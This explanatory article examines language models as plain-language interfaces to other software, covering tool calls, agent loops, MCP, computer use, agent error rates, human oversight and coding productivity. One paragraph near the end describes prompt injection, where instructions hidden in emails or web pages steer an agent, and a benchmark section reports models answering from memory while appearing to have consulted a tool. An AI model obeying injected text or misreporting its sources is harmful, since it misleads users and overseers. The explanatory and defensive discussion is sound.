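# Language models as a natural-language interface to other technologies, and whether the resulting speed outruns human oversight

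## What does it mean for a language model to be an interface, and where does speed come in?

A natural-language interface lets people operate a technology by saying or writing what they want in ordinary language. Researchers have built such interfaces since the 1960s, but nearly all of them served one narrow purpose. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have made them general-purpose. One typed sentence can now start a database search, a new computer program, a purchase or a job on a factory machine, without much of the skilled work these tasks used to require. As a result, more of these actions happen, and happen sooner, and people disagree about whether humans can still check and stop them.

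Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend, for under $300, that lands before 5 p.m. In 1985 that person would probably have phoned a travel agent, who had learned the codes for an airline reservation system that programmers had written and operators kept running. Later, travellers did the agent's job themselves on the web. The article counts ten steps in that process, ending in a three-page checkout with rental cars and insurance to decline. With the newer kind of interface, the traveller writes the request in a sentence, and the software runs the searches, compares the options and presents one.

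Using a language model as the interface saves labour, but it also removes steps that sometimes served as safety checks, even though nobody designed them for that. The travel agent might have asked whether "next weekend" meant this one or the one after. The traveller clicking through ten screens saw the date on several of them.

### The basic terms

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including program code and structured commands. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model becomes an interface when other software runs its output, usually through a tool call, which is a structured message that names a function in another system and supplies its inputs. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It acts, reads the result and chooses the next action until it determines that the task is done.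 A chatbot would answer the Chicago request with a list of flights, while an agent might also buy the ticket.

Oversight means people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an automated system does. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a train passenger can pull the emergency brake without knowing how trains work. An engineer reading yesterday's log may understand everything that happened, but it is too late to stop any of it.

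A system has a human in the loop if each action waits until a person approves it. It has a human on the loop if it acts without waiting while a person watches and can step in. The human is out of the loop if no one approves or supervises its actions. These definitions come largely from the debate over weapons, where Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to classify robots that can select targets and deliver force. It added that when supervision is very limited, a human on the loop is effectively out of it. The same applies in other fields, where someone who nominally watches forty agents while answering email is in much the same position.

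*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces this vocabulary to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using it, partly because whether a person is in the loop depends on how one draws the loop. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one in front, the driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only watches, and so is on the loop, if it is managing speed and distance. The objection is good, though for most purposes it is enough to say which action one means. The traveller who writes the Chicago sentence is in the loop for the decision to travel, and out of it for the purchase if the agent buys without asking.

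Speed was already part of this vocabulary in 2020. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, who told US senators that year that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that it could make decisions "at the speed of relevance".

### From punched cards to plain requests

For most of the history of computing, people had to translate what they wanted into instructions a computer could follow. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divides that history by who specifies what, and when. In batch processing, from about 1945, users wrote out the whole job in advance, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected the printout the next morning. One mistake could ruin the output, and getting a job right often took days. Programming languages made this easier by letting people use words and formulas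 instead of numeric machine codes, but programmers still had to spell out every step.

Time-sharing computers introduced the command line in the mid-1960s. Users entered one command at a time and could check the state of the system before entering the next. Menus and icons, which the Macintosh made popular from 1984, kept this back-and-forth but spared people from memorising commands. Nielsen counts all of this as one paradigm, in which the user has to know the steps and the computer does exactly what the user orders, even when the order is a mistake.

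Meanwhile a few researchers tried to let people skip the steps. The most famous early attempt is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT between 1968 and 1970. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes how the program took English instructions for a simple robot with a hand and an eye, moved toy objects, answered questions about the scene, and asked for clarification when it could not resolve a sentence from context. A user could tell it to put the green cone on the red block and then to take "the cone" off, and the program would pick the right cone. Its apparent understanding was limited to a simulated box of blocks that about fifty words could describe. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd said he had prepared the published dialogue line by line. A question close to one in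 the script would probably get an answer, but nobody had tried to make the program usable by people unfamiliar with it.

Databases were a more practical target. In their early days, only an expert programmer could retrieve information from them, and each request needed its own program. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) surveys systems designed to let people ask in ordinary language instead. LUNAR answered questions about the chemistry of moon rocks. LADDER, best known for its use with a database of US Navy ships, needed a new grammar for every new application. Chat-80 turned English questions into expressions in the programming language Prolog. In the mid-1980s, a system named ASK passed requests on to several databases, electronic mail and other programs, so the goal of running many systems from one sentence is about forty years old.

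In 1985 the market analysts at Ovum expected natural-language interfaces to be a standard option for database users by 1987, but they did not catch on. Copestake and Sparck Jones conceded in *Natural language interfaces to databases* (1990) that building them "proved much harder than was expected", and in 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues still classed them as research or exotic systems. Setting one up took long, tedious work, while forms and menus were improving. Users also could not tell what a system would accept, and after a few failed questions they might reasonably have decided to learn the query language instead. The MASQUE system, for example, could give the capitals of the countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden", but not of those "bordering the Baltic and Sweden".

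These troubles came from a trade-off between coverage and correctness. *Never the Number* (2026) reviews this work and notes that systems covering a wide range of language are hard to make correct, so the correct ones are usually narrow. Some designers deliberately chose narrow coverage. In 2003 Popescu and colleagues defined a class of questions that a system could answer with a guarantee of correctness, and had it refuse all others.

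### What language models changed

Language models make the opposite trade-off. Because they learn from all kinds of text, nobody has to write separate grammars for moon rocks and ships, and they can usually handle clumsy or misspelt requests. They also write code, so they can turn a request into a new program within a minute instead of only querying one database.

Language models also fail differently from older interfaces. An older system rejected any sentence it could not parse, which was irritating but safe. A language model can ask what the user meant, but it can also produce a plausible command that the user did not intend, and the software behind it will run that command just as it would a correct one. *Never the Number* addresses this by keeping the model out of every part of the system that affects whether an answer is correct, and by showing users the question the system will answer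 before it does so.

Stack Overflow's *AI isn't the app, it's the UI* (2023) took the early, cautious view that a model works best as a translation layer between unpredictable people and predictable software. It argued that because a model can always break a rule, its choices should be few, visible and safe, and it should not act as an unsupervised agent. Developers adopted models as translation layers but mostly ignored the advice about agents.

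The user's role is now to state the result they want and leave the method to the machine, which Nielsen calls "intent-based outcome specification". Nielsen's 2023 article gives the example of a pulp magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit, which took one sentence and a few seconds to make but would once have required hundreds of Photoshop commands. Nielsen doubts that "interaction" is still the right word, because the user and the machine no longer take turns, and warns that people who don't know how something was done will find it harder to correct.

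In *Intent by Discovery*, a later work, Nielsen describes the user's role as changing from operator to supervisor. A usable request now has to state the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and the limits on what the system may do by itself. "Plan my Chicago trip" leaves out the budget and whether the software may buy anything. Nielsen estimates that about half the population of rich countries doesn't read and write well enough to specify all this well. Plain language is more likely to remove the need for a programmer than the difficulty of saying what one wants.

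### Schmidt's "text to action"

Many people first heard a version of this idea from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In May 2024 he told Gardels in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview for the magazine Noema, that the most profound development under way was "text to action". A person asks for software that does a certain thing, and the system writes it. "You just say it and it transpires," Schmidt said. He imagined programmers that do what one asks around the clock, and millions of agents.

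Schmidt went further in a talk at Stanford, which circulated that August. According to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, he described a step from "arbitrary language to arbitrary digital command" and invited the students to imagine ordering a copy of TikTok, including its users and music. They would tell the system to make the program in 30 seconds, release it, and, if it had not gone viral within an hour, try something different along the same lines. Later in the talk, he denied arguing that anyone should illegally steal the music. The instruction to try again matters more for oversight, because the system would judge its own result and act again without consulting anyone.

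Schmidt saw some of the difficulty. When a student asked how such systems would come to do what people want, Schmidt answered that there must be tests to show whether they had succeeded. Schmidt also told Gardels that checking new models would end up with "AI checking AI", since the job was too hard for human monitors alone. The forecast has held up well in substance but not on speed. Agents now write and run whole programs from a plain request, but Nielsen notes that demanding AI jobs can take from ten minutes to many hours.

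### Three meanings of speed

People use the word "speed" loosely here. It can mean that one action takes less time, that more actions run at once, or that fewer people stand between the request and the result. The TikTok order involves all three, which is why it sounds so alarming, but they don't have to occur together.

Nielsen's magazine cover is an example of a single action taking less time, which gives people less time to interrupt it. Little oversight is lost if the result then sits in a folder until a person looks at it.

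Running more actions at once also gets work done faster, even if each action is slow. A hundred agents that each need an hour per job will together finish more than one job a minute. The pressure falls on whoever has to review the results, and Nielsen expects judging the work to become the bottleneck as doing it becomes easier.

A language interface also saves time by removing people from the process. The expert who once wrote each database query was slow, and requests waited in a queue, so leaving the expert out saves time even if the machine is no quicker at the task. It also removes someone who might have objected. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment by a large group of researchers, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight."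 In his account, a chatbot keeps the human in the loop, while an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. Such a run is slow enough that people have plenty of time to intervene, but they have no particular reason to unless the agent reports as it goes.

### Speed risk, error and misuse

Speed risk is the risk that actions are too fast or too numerous for people to check or stop them before they cause harm. The worry is older than language models; the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in 1960. It is easy to confuse with the simpler worries that a model is wrong or that someone is misusing it.

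One way to tell whether speed caused a failure is to ask whether more time would have prevented it. Suppose a shop tells an agent to refund customers whose parcels came late, and the agent refunds everybody. If a clerk would have caught the mistake given ten minutes with the list of payments, but the money went out before anyone could check, speed caused the loss. If the clerk had those ten minutes and approved the list anyway, because the agent's explanation was persuasive or the delivery records were wrong, a slower agent would have cost the shop just as much. And if the person typing the request meant to drain the account, the problem began with that person's intent, before the agent acted.

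Real cases will often involve both error and speed, with a system making a harmful mistake too quickly for people to catch it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report predicts that agents will make the ordinary unreliability of AI worse, because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Better models would help by making fewer mistakes per action, but how much they help depends on how many actions they take. An agent that errs half as often per action but takes ten times as many actions in a day makes five times as many mistakes.

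## How does a sentence become an action by another system?

Suppose an employee of an online shop types, "Refund Maria Lopez for the order that came late, and let her know." The language model that receives this sentence cannot directly operate the shop's bank account or mail server. It can only write tool calls, which other software runs. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes this arrangement as a contract. The other software matters for oversight because it is the last place where anyone can check or refuse a request before it takes effect.

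### One refund, step by step

Before the employee types anything, a developer has given the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The entry for refunds might look like this:

```
name:         issue_refund
description:  Returns money to the card used for an order.
              Use only for paid orders. Cannot be undone.
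inputs:       order_id  text, required, e.g. "A-20417"
              amount    number, required, in dollars
              reason    one of: late, damaged, other
```

The model doesn't have access to the code of the program behind this entry. If that program also emails the customer automatically, and the description doesn't mention it, Lopez will probably get two emails. An older Anthropic guide, *Tool use (function calling)*, compares a good and a poor description of a tool that looks up share prices. Both state that the tool gets the stock price for a ticker, but only the good one includes when to use the tool, what data comes back and what a ticker is.

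The employee gave no order number, so the model's first call will probably be a search for Lopez's recent orders. The shop's software runs the search and returns two, one of which arrived nine days late. The model then writes a second call:

```
{ "id": "call_02",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-20417",
             "amount": 84.00,
             "reason": "late" } }
```

The shop's program reads the name and the inputs and runs the same code that a clerk's "refund" button would run. It can also cap the amount or hold the call until a manager approves. Once the payment goes through, the program returns a confirmation with the same id as the call, so the model can match the result to its request. The model then writes a third call containing the email to Lopez, reads the confirmation, and tells the employee that the job is done.

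This works as a short loop. The program sends the model the conversation and the tool list. If the reply contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. No step requires a person, so a developer who wants a person involved has to add a step for that. Some tools run on the AI company's servers. When Claude, Anthropic's model, searches the web or runs code this way, it may go through the loop several times before any reply reaches the developer, who sees afterwards what ran.

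Developers rarely add an approval step, at least in the designs they publish. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting boxes on a screen. In 68% of them, a model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, with no person in between. Only 167 workflows, or 2.78%, had a human approval step before the action. Many of the public workflows are templates and demonstrations, and a company may well add approvals to its private copy. Some workflows without an approval step also leave the final action to a person. One, for example, writes replies to incoming email but saves them as drafts.

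### Keeping the output valid

Ordinary software needs input in an exact format. If the model put "about eighty dollars" in the amount field, the refund program would reject the call or crash. Developers can specify the format in their instructions, but the model may not follow them. A stricter method is constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and software picks one. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break the schema before the software chooses. After "amount", only the characters of a number remain, and after "reason", only the three permitted words.

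This guarantees only the form of a call, so a refund of $840.00 is as valid as one of $84.00. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found a corresponding shift in errors, with wrong types and made-up inputs becoming less common than choosing the wrong tool, missing information or repeating a call for no reason.

### How models learned to use tools

Toolformer, an influential research project from 2023, trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine, a translation system or a calendar. The researchers had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included, so nobody had to label examples by hand.

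ReAct, from about the same time, could work without extra training. The model follows instructions to alternate between written reasoning and actions, and the result of each action goes into the text before the next piece of reasoning. In the refund example, the model might write that it needs an order number, run the search, and then note that only one of the two orders was late. The agent loop is essentially this pattern with better-trained models.

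AI companies now train their models to use tools. Anthropic publishes standard tools for running commands, editing files and controlling a desktop or browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. It tells developers to expect Claude to call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same things.

### Code as a general way to act

A shop can describe thirty tools to a model, but it can't provide one for every job its staff may think of. A tool that runs code can handle most of the remaining jobs. If an employee asks for refunds for everyone whose November parcel was more than a week late, the model can write a short program that finds the orders, works out each amount and calls the refund function 400 times. Code is precise, and when it fails, it usually returns an error message the model can use to try again. Many design files and machine instructions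 are also text, so the model can write those too.

Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a test with 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on the first try when it had a command line, scripts and a library of ready-made recipes for common chores, and 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Much of the gap came from the recipes. On tasks that no recipe covered, the better-equipped setup lost its advantage, and most models did worse with it than without it.

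Code also changes what a reviewer has to look at. With 400 separate refund calls, the shop has 400 chances to notice that something is wrong, but with a script it has only one, before the script runs, and the reviewer must be able to read code.

### A shared standard for connections

Developers used to write a separate connector for each pair of AI application and business system, so ten applications and a hundred systems could need a thousand connectors. With a common standard, each application and each system needs only one, for a total of 110. The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). The owner of a system runs a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the available tools and answers calls to them. Any application that follows the protocol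 can then use those tools.

The project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a complete call, an ordinary web request of a few lines that names the method "tools/call", the tool "search" and the search term "otters". The same announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise during the year. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. A better sign is that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries at Honeycomb, a company whose customers query data about their own software.

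The new version also has two features that help with oversight. Each request's header now includes the tool's name, so a company can block or limit certain tools at a single checkpoint without inspecting the contents of every message. A tool can also pause during a call to get confirmation or a missing value from the user. The database company Supabase wants to use this to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. The database's owner would then decide when a person must confirm, regardless of what the AI application would have done.

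### Software that has only a screen

Many programs, such as an old accounting package, offer no connection of this kind, but an agent can still operate them roughly as a person does. The model receives a screenshot and writes a call to click at a certain point or type certain words. Another program carries out the call and sends back a new screenshot. Developers call this computer use, and it is the same loop with the whole computer as the tool. Google used to offer it through a separate model but has built it into the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, as The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports.

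The best models complete more than four in five tasks on OSWorld, the usual test of this skill, which checks only the final state of the machine. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and scored progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the original test and 75.7% on this one. Typical failures across models included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. *OS-Omni* (2026), a November test across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, found that agents are still far from robust on long jobs, especially those that require keeping track of what has already changed.

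Working through a screen is also slow. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that it takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the harder OSWorld 2.0 and scores 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. At that pace, an employee who is watching has time to step in, but few people will keep watching for 40 minutes.

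### Language models that run other AI models

The system behind a tool can itself be an AI model. HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, used a language model to control specialised models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Someone who sends a photograph and asks for a spoken description needs one model that describes images and another that produces speech, but doesn't have to know that either exists. The language model splits the request into these two tasks, picks a model for each based on the models' written descriptions, passes the output of the first to the second, and writes the reply.

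A more careful test comes from medicine, where doctors have many digital risk calculators but often don't use them, partly because the calculators are awkward. Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, used a language model as the interface to three of them. QRisk3, a formula that British guidelines recommend, estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The second calculator makes a similar estimate with a machine-learning model. The third, CHA2DS2-VASc, is a simple points score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The language model could also consult the official treatment guidelines and papers on the scores.

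The system follows the ReAct pattern. At step *t*, the model has a history *h<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*) of its observations *o* and actions *a*. It uses this history to choose the next action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which is either a tool call or written reasoning. Reasoning changes nothing outside the model, but it is added to the history and so affects later choices. In one example, the model ran QRisk3 for a 56-year-old man and reported a ten-year risk of 13.3%. When asked what would happen if his systolic blood pressure fell to 110, it ran the calculator again and got 8.9%.

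The researchers then wrote 127 questions about heart-disease risk and 106 about stroke risk, covering what a doctor might want to know before, during and after using a score. They asked the same language models these questions with and without the tools.

| Questions | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (127) | 126 correct | 44% correct (GPT-4), 50% (GPT-4o) |
| Stroke (106) | 104 correct | 79 correct |

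The failures without tools often involved made-up information. When asked repeatedly for the 21 factors in QRisk3, GPT-4 left out at least one every time and made some up in nine answers out of ten. The researchers found no made-up information in the answers produced with the tools, and a "source" function showed which tool had run and with what inputs, so a doctor could check.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the tools, because some questions about heart disease could not be answered without running the calculator. The researchers also wrote clear questions, and they acknowledge that they did not test badly posed ones. No doctors took part. The study is good evidence that even a language model from 2023 can pass a well-formed request to a medical calculator and report the answer correctly, but weak evidence about what happens when a tired doctor types half a sentence.

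The n8n collection includes a current business system of the same general kind. Someone uploads an invoice to the chat service Slack, text-recognition software reads the image, and Claude picks out the supplier and the amount due. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. In ambiguous cases, a person gets a Slack message and chooses whether to mark the invoice as paid, mark it as unpaid or archive it. Unlike in HuggingGPT, the designer fixed the order of the steps, so the language model has fewer chances to make mistakes. But as Tang and colleagues point out, the checks don't compare the result with the original invoice, so a misread amount could still get through.

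### Where meaning gets lost

The employee's sentence about Maria Lopez is ambiguous. A refund "for the order that came late" could mean the $84.00 she paid for the goods or the $6.50 for delivery. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a 2024 study in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. Newer models ask more readily. OpenAI describes Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding product, if nobody replies, Astra continues with reasonable assumptions but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. This is sensible, but it leaves the model to judge which decisions are consequential.

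Even professional testers overlook ambiguity. tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, included tasks in which a customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't settle which one to use, so an agent could fail by chance. In *J-tau*, a corrected Japanese version, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid for reasons like this.

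Wrong values are a more ordinary problem. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested consistently got the value or type of an input wrong. One model specialised for tool use got 97.5% of calls right with tools written in Python and 65% with tools in Java. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), half of the failures came from agents that followed the right steps with the right tools but misread something in an image. These mistakes are hard to catch because a wrong order number, for example, looks valid.

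A model may call a tool that doesn't exist or misremember the name of a real one, but these errors are easier to deal with. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a program can catch them by comparing each call with the list of real tools. The same comparison catches unknown inputs, missing inputs and values of the wrong type, but not a call to the wrong real tool with inputs that happen to fit. If the shop also had a tool for store credit that took an order number and an amount, the model could use it by mistake and the call would pass the check.

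An agent can also misreport what it found. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, and set up the tools to return answers that differed from what a model might remember. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its answer properly in 86.33% of cases. It failed to make a valid call in 11.8%, ignored the result in 1.74%, and added invented data in 0.13%. So the better models usually report a result faithfully once they have it, and the greater danger is that they answer from memory but appear to have looked the answer up. Weaker models did worse on both counts, and the small Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30% of cases. The test did not include Astra or the other leading models of autumn 2026.

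Finally, the text an agent reads may contain instructions from somebody else. An email or web page reaches the model in the same text stream as the employee's request, and the model may treat a sentence in it as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Google trains Gemini to resist it and offers businesses two optional safeguards. One requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an attack. Limits in the surrounding software also help. For example, a $100 cap on refunds still applies if an attack succeeds.

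### How often agents get it wrong

J-tau is the closest thing to a test of the Lopez refund. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes records with tools. Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of telecom tasks, 90.7% of airline tasks and 84.5% of retail tasks. The retail failures overstate how often the agent errs, because the simulated customers caused many of them. Yano and colleagues had another AI model assign blame for the failures of GLM-5.2, an open model with similar scores. Of 342 retail runs, 63 failed, and the model attributed 23 failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the test itself. By this method, the agent's own error rate was about 7% in retail and about 1% in telecom. Real customers also cause confusion, so these lower rates may understate how often tasks would fail in practice.

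Older tau-bench scores can be too high because the benchmark's software left out runs in which the agent repeatedly returned nothing. This helped the weakest models most. One small model's score on the airline tasks fell from 93.3% to 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures.

Results are worse where tasks cross several business systems. On AutomationBench, an automation test from the software company Zapier, Astra completed 41.4% of tasks, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested models on 1,000 tasks using real MCP servers. The best model in February completed 62.3%, and the errors were concentrated in how models used the tools.

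Longer jobs fail more often partly because each step adds a chance of error. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error makes the whole job fail, it finishes *n* steps correctly with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 99% per step, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they notice and repair errors.

Agents are also inconsistent. In the Mac test, the best setup solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. The second number is more useful to a shop that wants to leave refunds to an agent overnight.

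### Dijkstra's objection

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought programming computers in natural language was a mistake. In a short essay from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal languages are useful because their rules exclude much of the nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary speech. He pointed out that mathematics progressed slowly while people wrote it in words and sped up once they had symbols. He also doubted that a machine that accepted plain language would save work, since a vaguer interface can mean more work for both the person and the machine.

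Designers have found smaller versions of the same problem. In *When Words Cannot Describe*, Piras notes that "make it bigger" is too open to interpretation, unlike a slider, and that clicking on part of a picture is easier than describing it.

The usual reply is that the sentence no longer has to serve as the program, because a model can ask what the user meant, write the formal version itself, test it and revise it. This answers much of the objection. The call that refunds Lopez is a formal statement with an order number and an exact amount, and everything after it is as precise as Dijkstra wanted. Testing also helps, because if the order number doesn't exist, the refund program returns an error and the model can search again.

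But a test can only catch a misreading that causes something to fail. If the employee meant the $6.50 delivery charge, a refund of $84.00 produces the same success message as the correct refund, so the model doesn't revise it. Only the employee knows what was meant, and they may never read the precise version of the request. This is easy to fix for a single refund by showing the employee a line that asks whether to send Maria Lopez $84.00. A script that refunds 400 customers is just as precise, but most people who can describe the task in a sentence would be unable to check the script.

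## How much faster is software made from plain-language requests?

Software is the best place to measure how much a plain-language interface speeds up work, because professional programmers can read a script before it runs and their employers keep detailed records of who wrote what, who checked it and whether it broke. Agents have multiplied the amount of code that some companies produce, but finished work has grown much less, and some of the time saved in writing code now goes into checking it.

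### From request to release

Suppose the online shop wants a page where customers can request refunds themselves. Someone describes the page, and a programmer or an agent writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shop's shared code. Automated tests run, and usually another programmer reads the changes and approves them or sends them back. Once the code's author merges the approved changes into the shared code, the shop can release the new version. If the page causes trouble, someone reverts, or removes, the change.

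An agent can now turn a description into a pull request without help, running the tests and fixing its own errors, even on jobs that would take a skilled person a working day or more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all of the code. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. If a colleague spent ten minutes reviewing each of those 27, the reviews would take four and a half hours.

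Writing code faster shortens only part of this process. If writing code takes a fraction *w* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *w*) + *w*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose the refund page takes ten days, including two spent writing code. An agent that writes code ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.2 days, making the whole process about 1.2 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, deciding, waiting, reviewing and releasing would still take eight days.

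### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic, the extreme case, reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic's own use of Claude takes so much computing that, at the prices customers pay, it first cost more than the company's staff in April, excluding stock-based pay. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

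Other companies report lower shares. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The figure was just over a quarter in late 2024. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, Thubron lists similar claims from other firms, including 60% at Airbnb, more than 65% at Snap, and a rise from 29% to 84% in four months at the financial company Chime. Thubron warns that some of these numbers refer to new code, while others refer to shipped code or any work in which AI assisted.

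The most careful measurement comes from *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tracked 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Their system recorded which characters came from a person and which from an AI tool as each change was written, so they didn't have to guess afterwards. By the end, AI accounted for nearly 70% of the code whose origin they knew. This figure doesn't separate agents from autocomplete, which suggests the next few words while a programmer types.

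### Why more code is not the same as more useful work

Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution" or specify how much of Claude's code ships without human edits, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. A clear definition would help, but the amount of code would still be a poor measure, because a programmer who replaces 500 confusing lines with 50 good ones improves the program while reducing its line count.

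Models also tend to use more lines for the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked at ten developers who completed some tasks with AI and some without, and found that they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. When code takes little effort to write, people also ask for things they would not have bothered to write by hand. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data, which would once have taken days, even though a plain chart would have been enough.

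In June 2026, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer but called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower.

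Kwa estimated how an eightfold rise in code would affect a researcher's total output. The simplest calculation uses a standard economic formula, *V* = *C*<sup>*a*</sup> × *N*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, where *V* is the value of the work, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is everything else the researcher does, and *a* is the share of time spent coding before AI. If that share was half and nothing else sped up, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the value. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

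The result depends on whether a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If half the new code is padding, the useful increase is fourfold and the gain falls to twofold. The formula gives a gain of 6.7 for the 45-fold figure in the filing, but padding becomes a more serious concern as the multiple grows.

METR later spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Employees who used the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that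 METR attributed roughly 80% of this acceleration to AI and treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence.

The comparison isn't exact, because better models also depend on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a company that writes 45 times as much code per engineer but improves its main product twice as fast has not become 45 times as productive.

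### What the controlled trials found

A trial can measure time saved more directly, by having people do comparable tasks with and without AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes two early results. In one experiment, programmers who built a small web server with the assistant GitHub Copilot were 55.8% more productive. Three later field experiments with 4,867 developers found a smaller gain of 26% in completed tasks.

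In METR's well-known trial of early 2025, by contrast, developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They nevertheless believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The sixteen participants were experienced developers working on mature open-source projects they already knew well. They listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

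The slowdown measured in the trial is now out of date. It came from older tools, used by people who had little to gain from help with their own code. The participants' mistaken belief that they had worked faster matters more, since many of the larger speedups reported in this field are people's estimates of their own speed.

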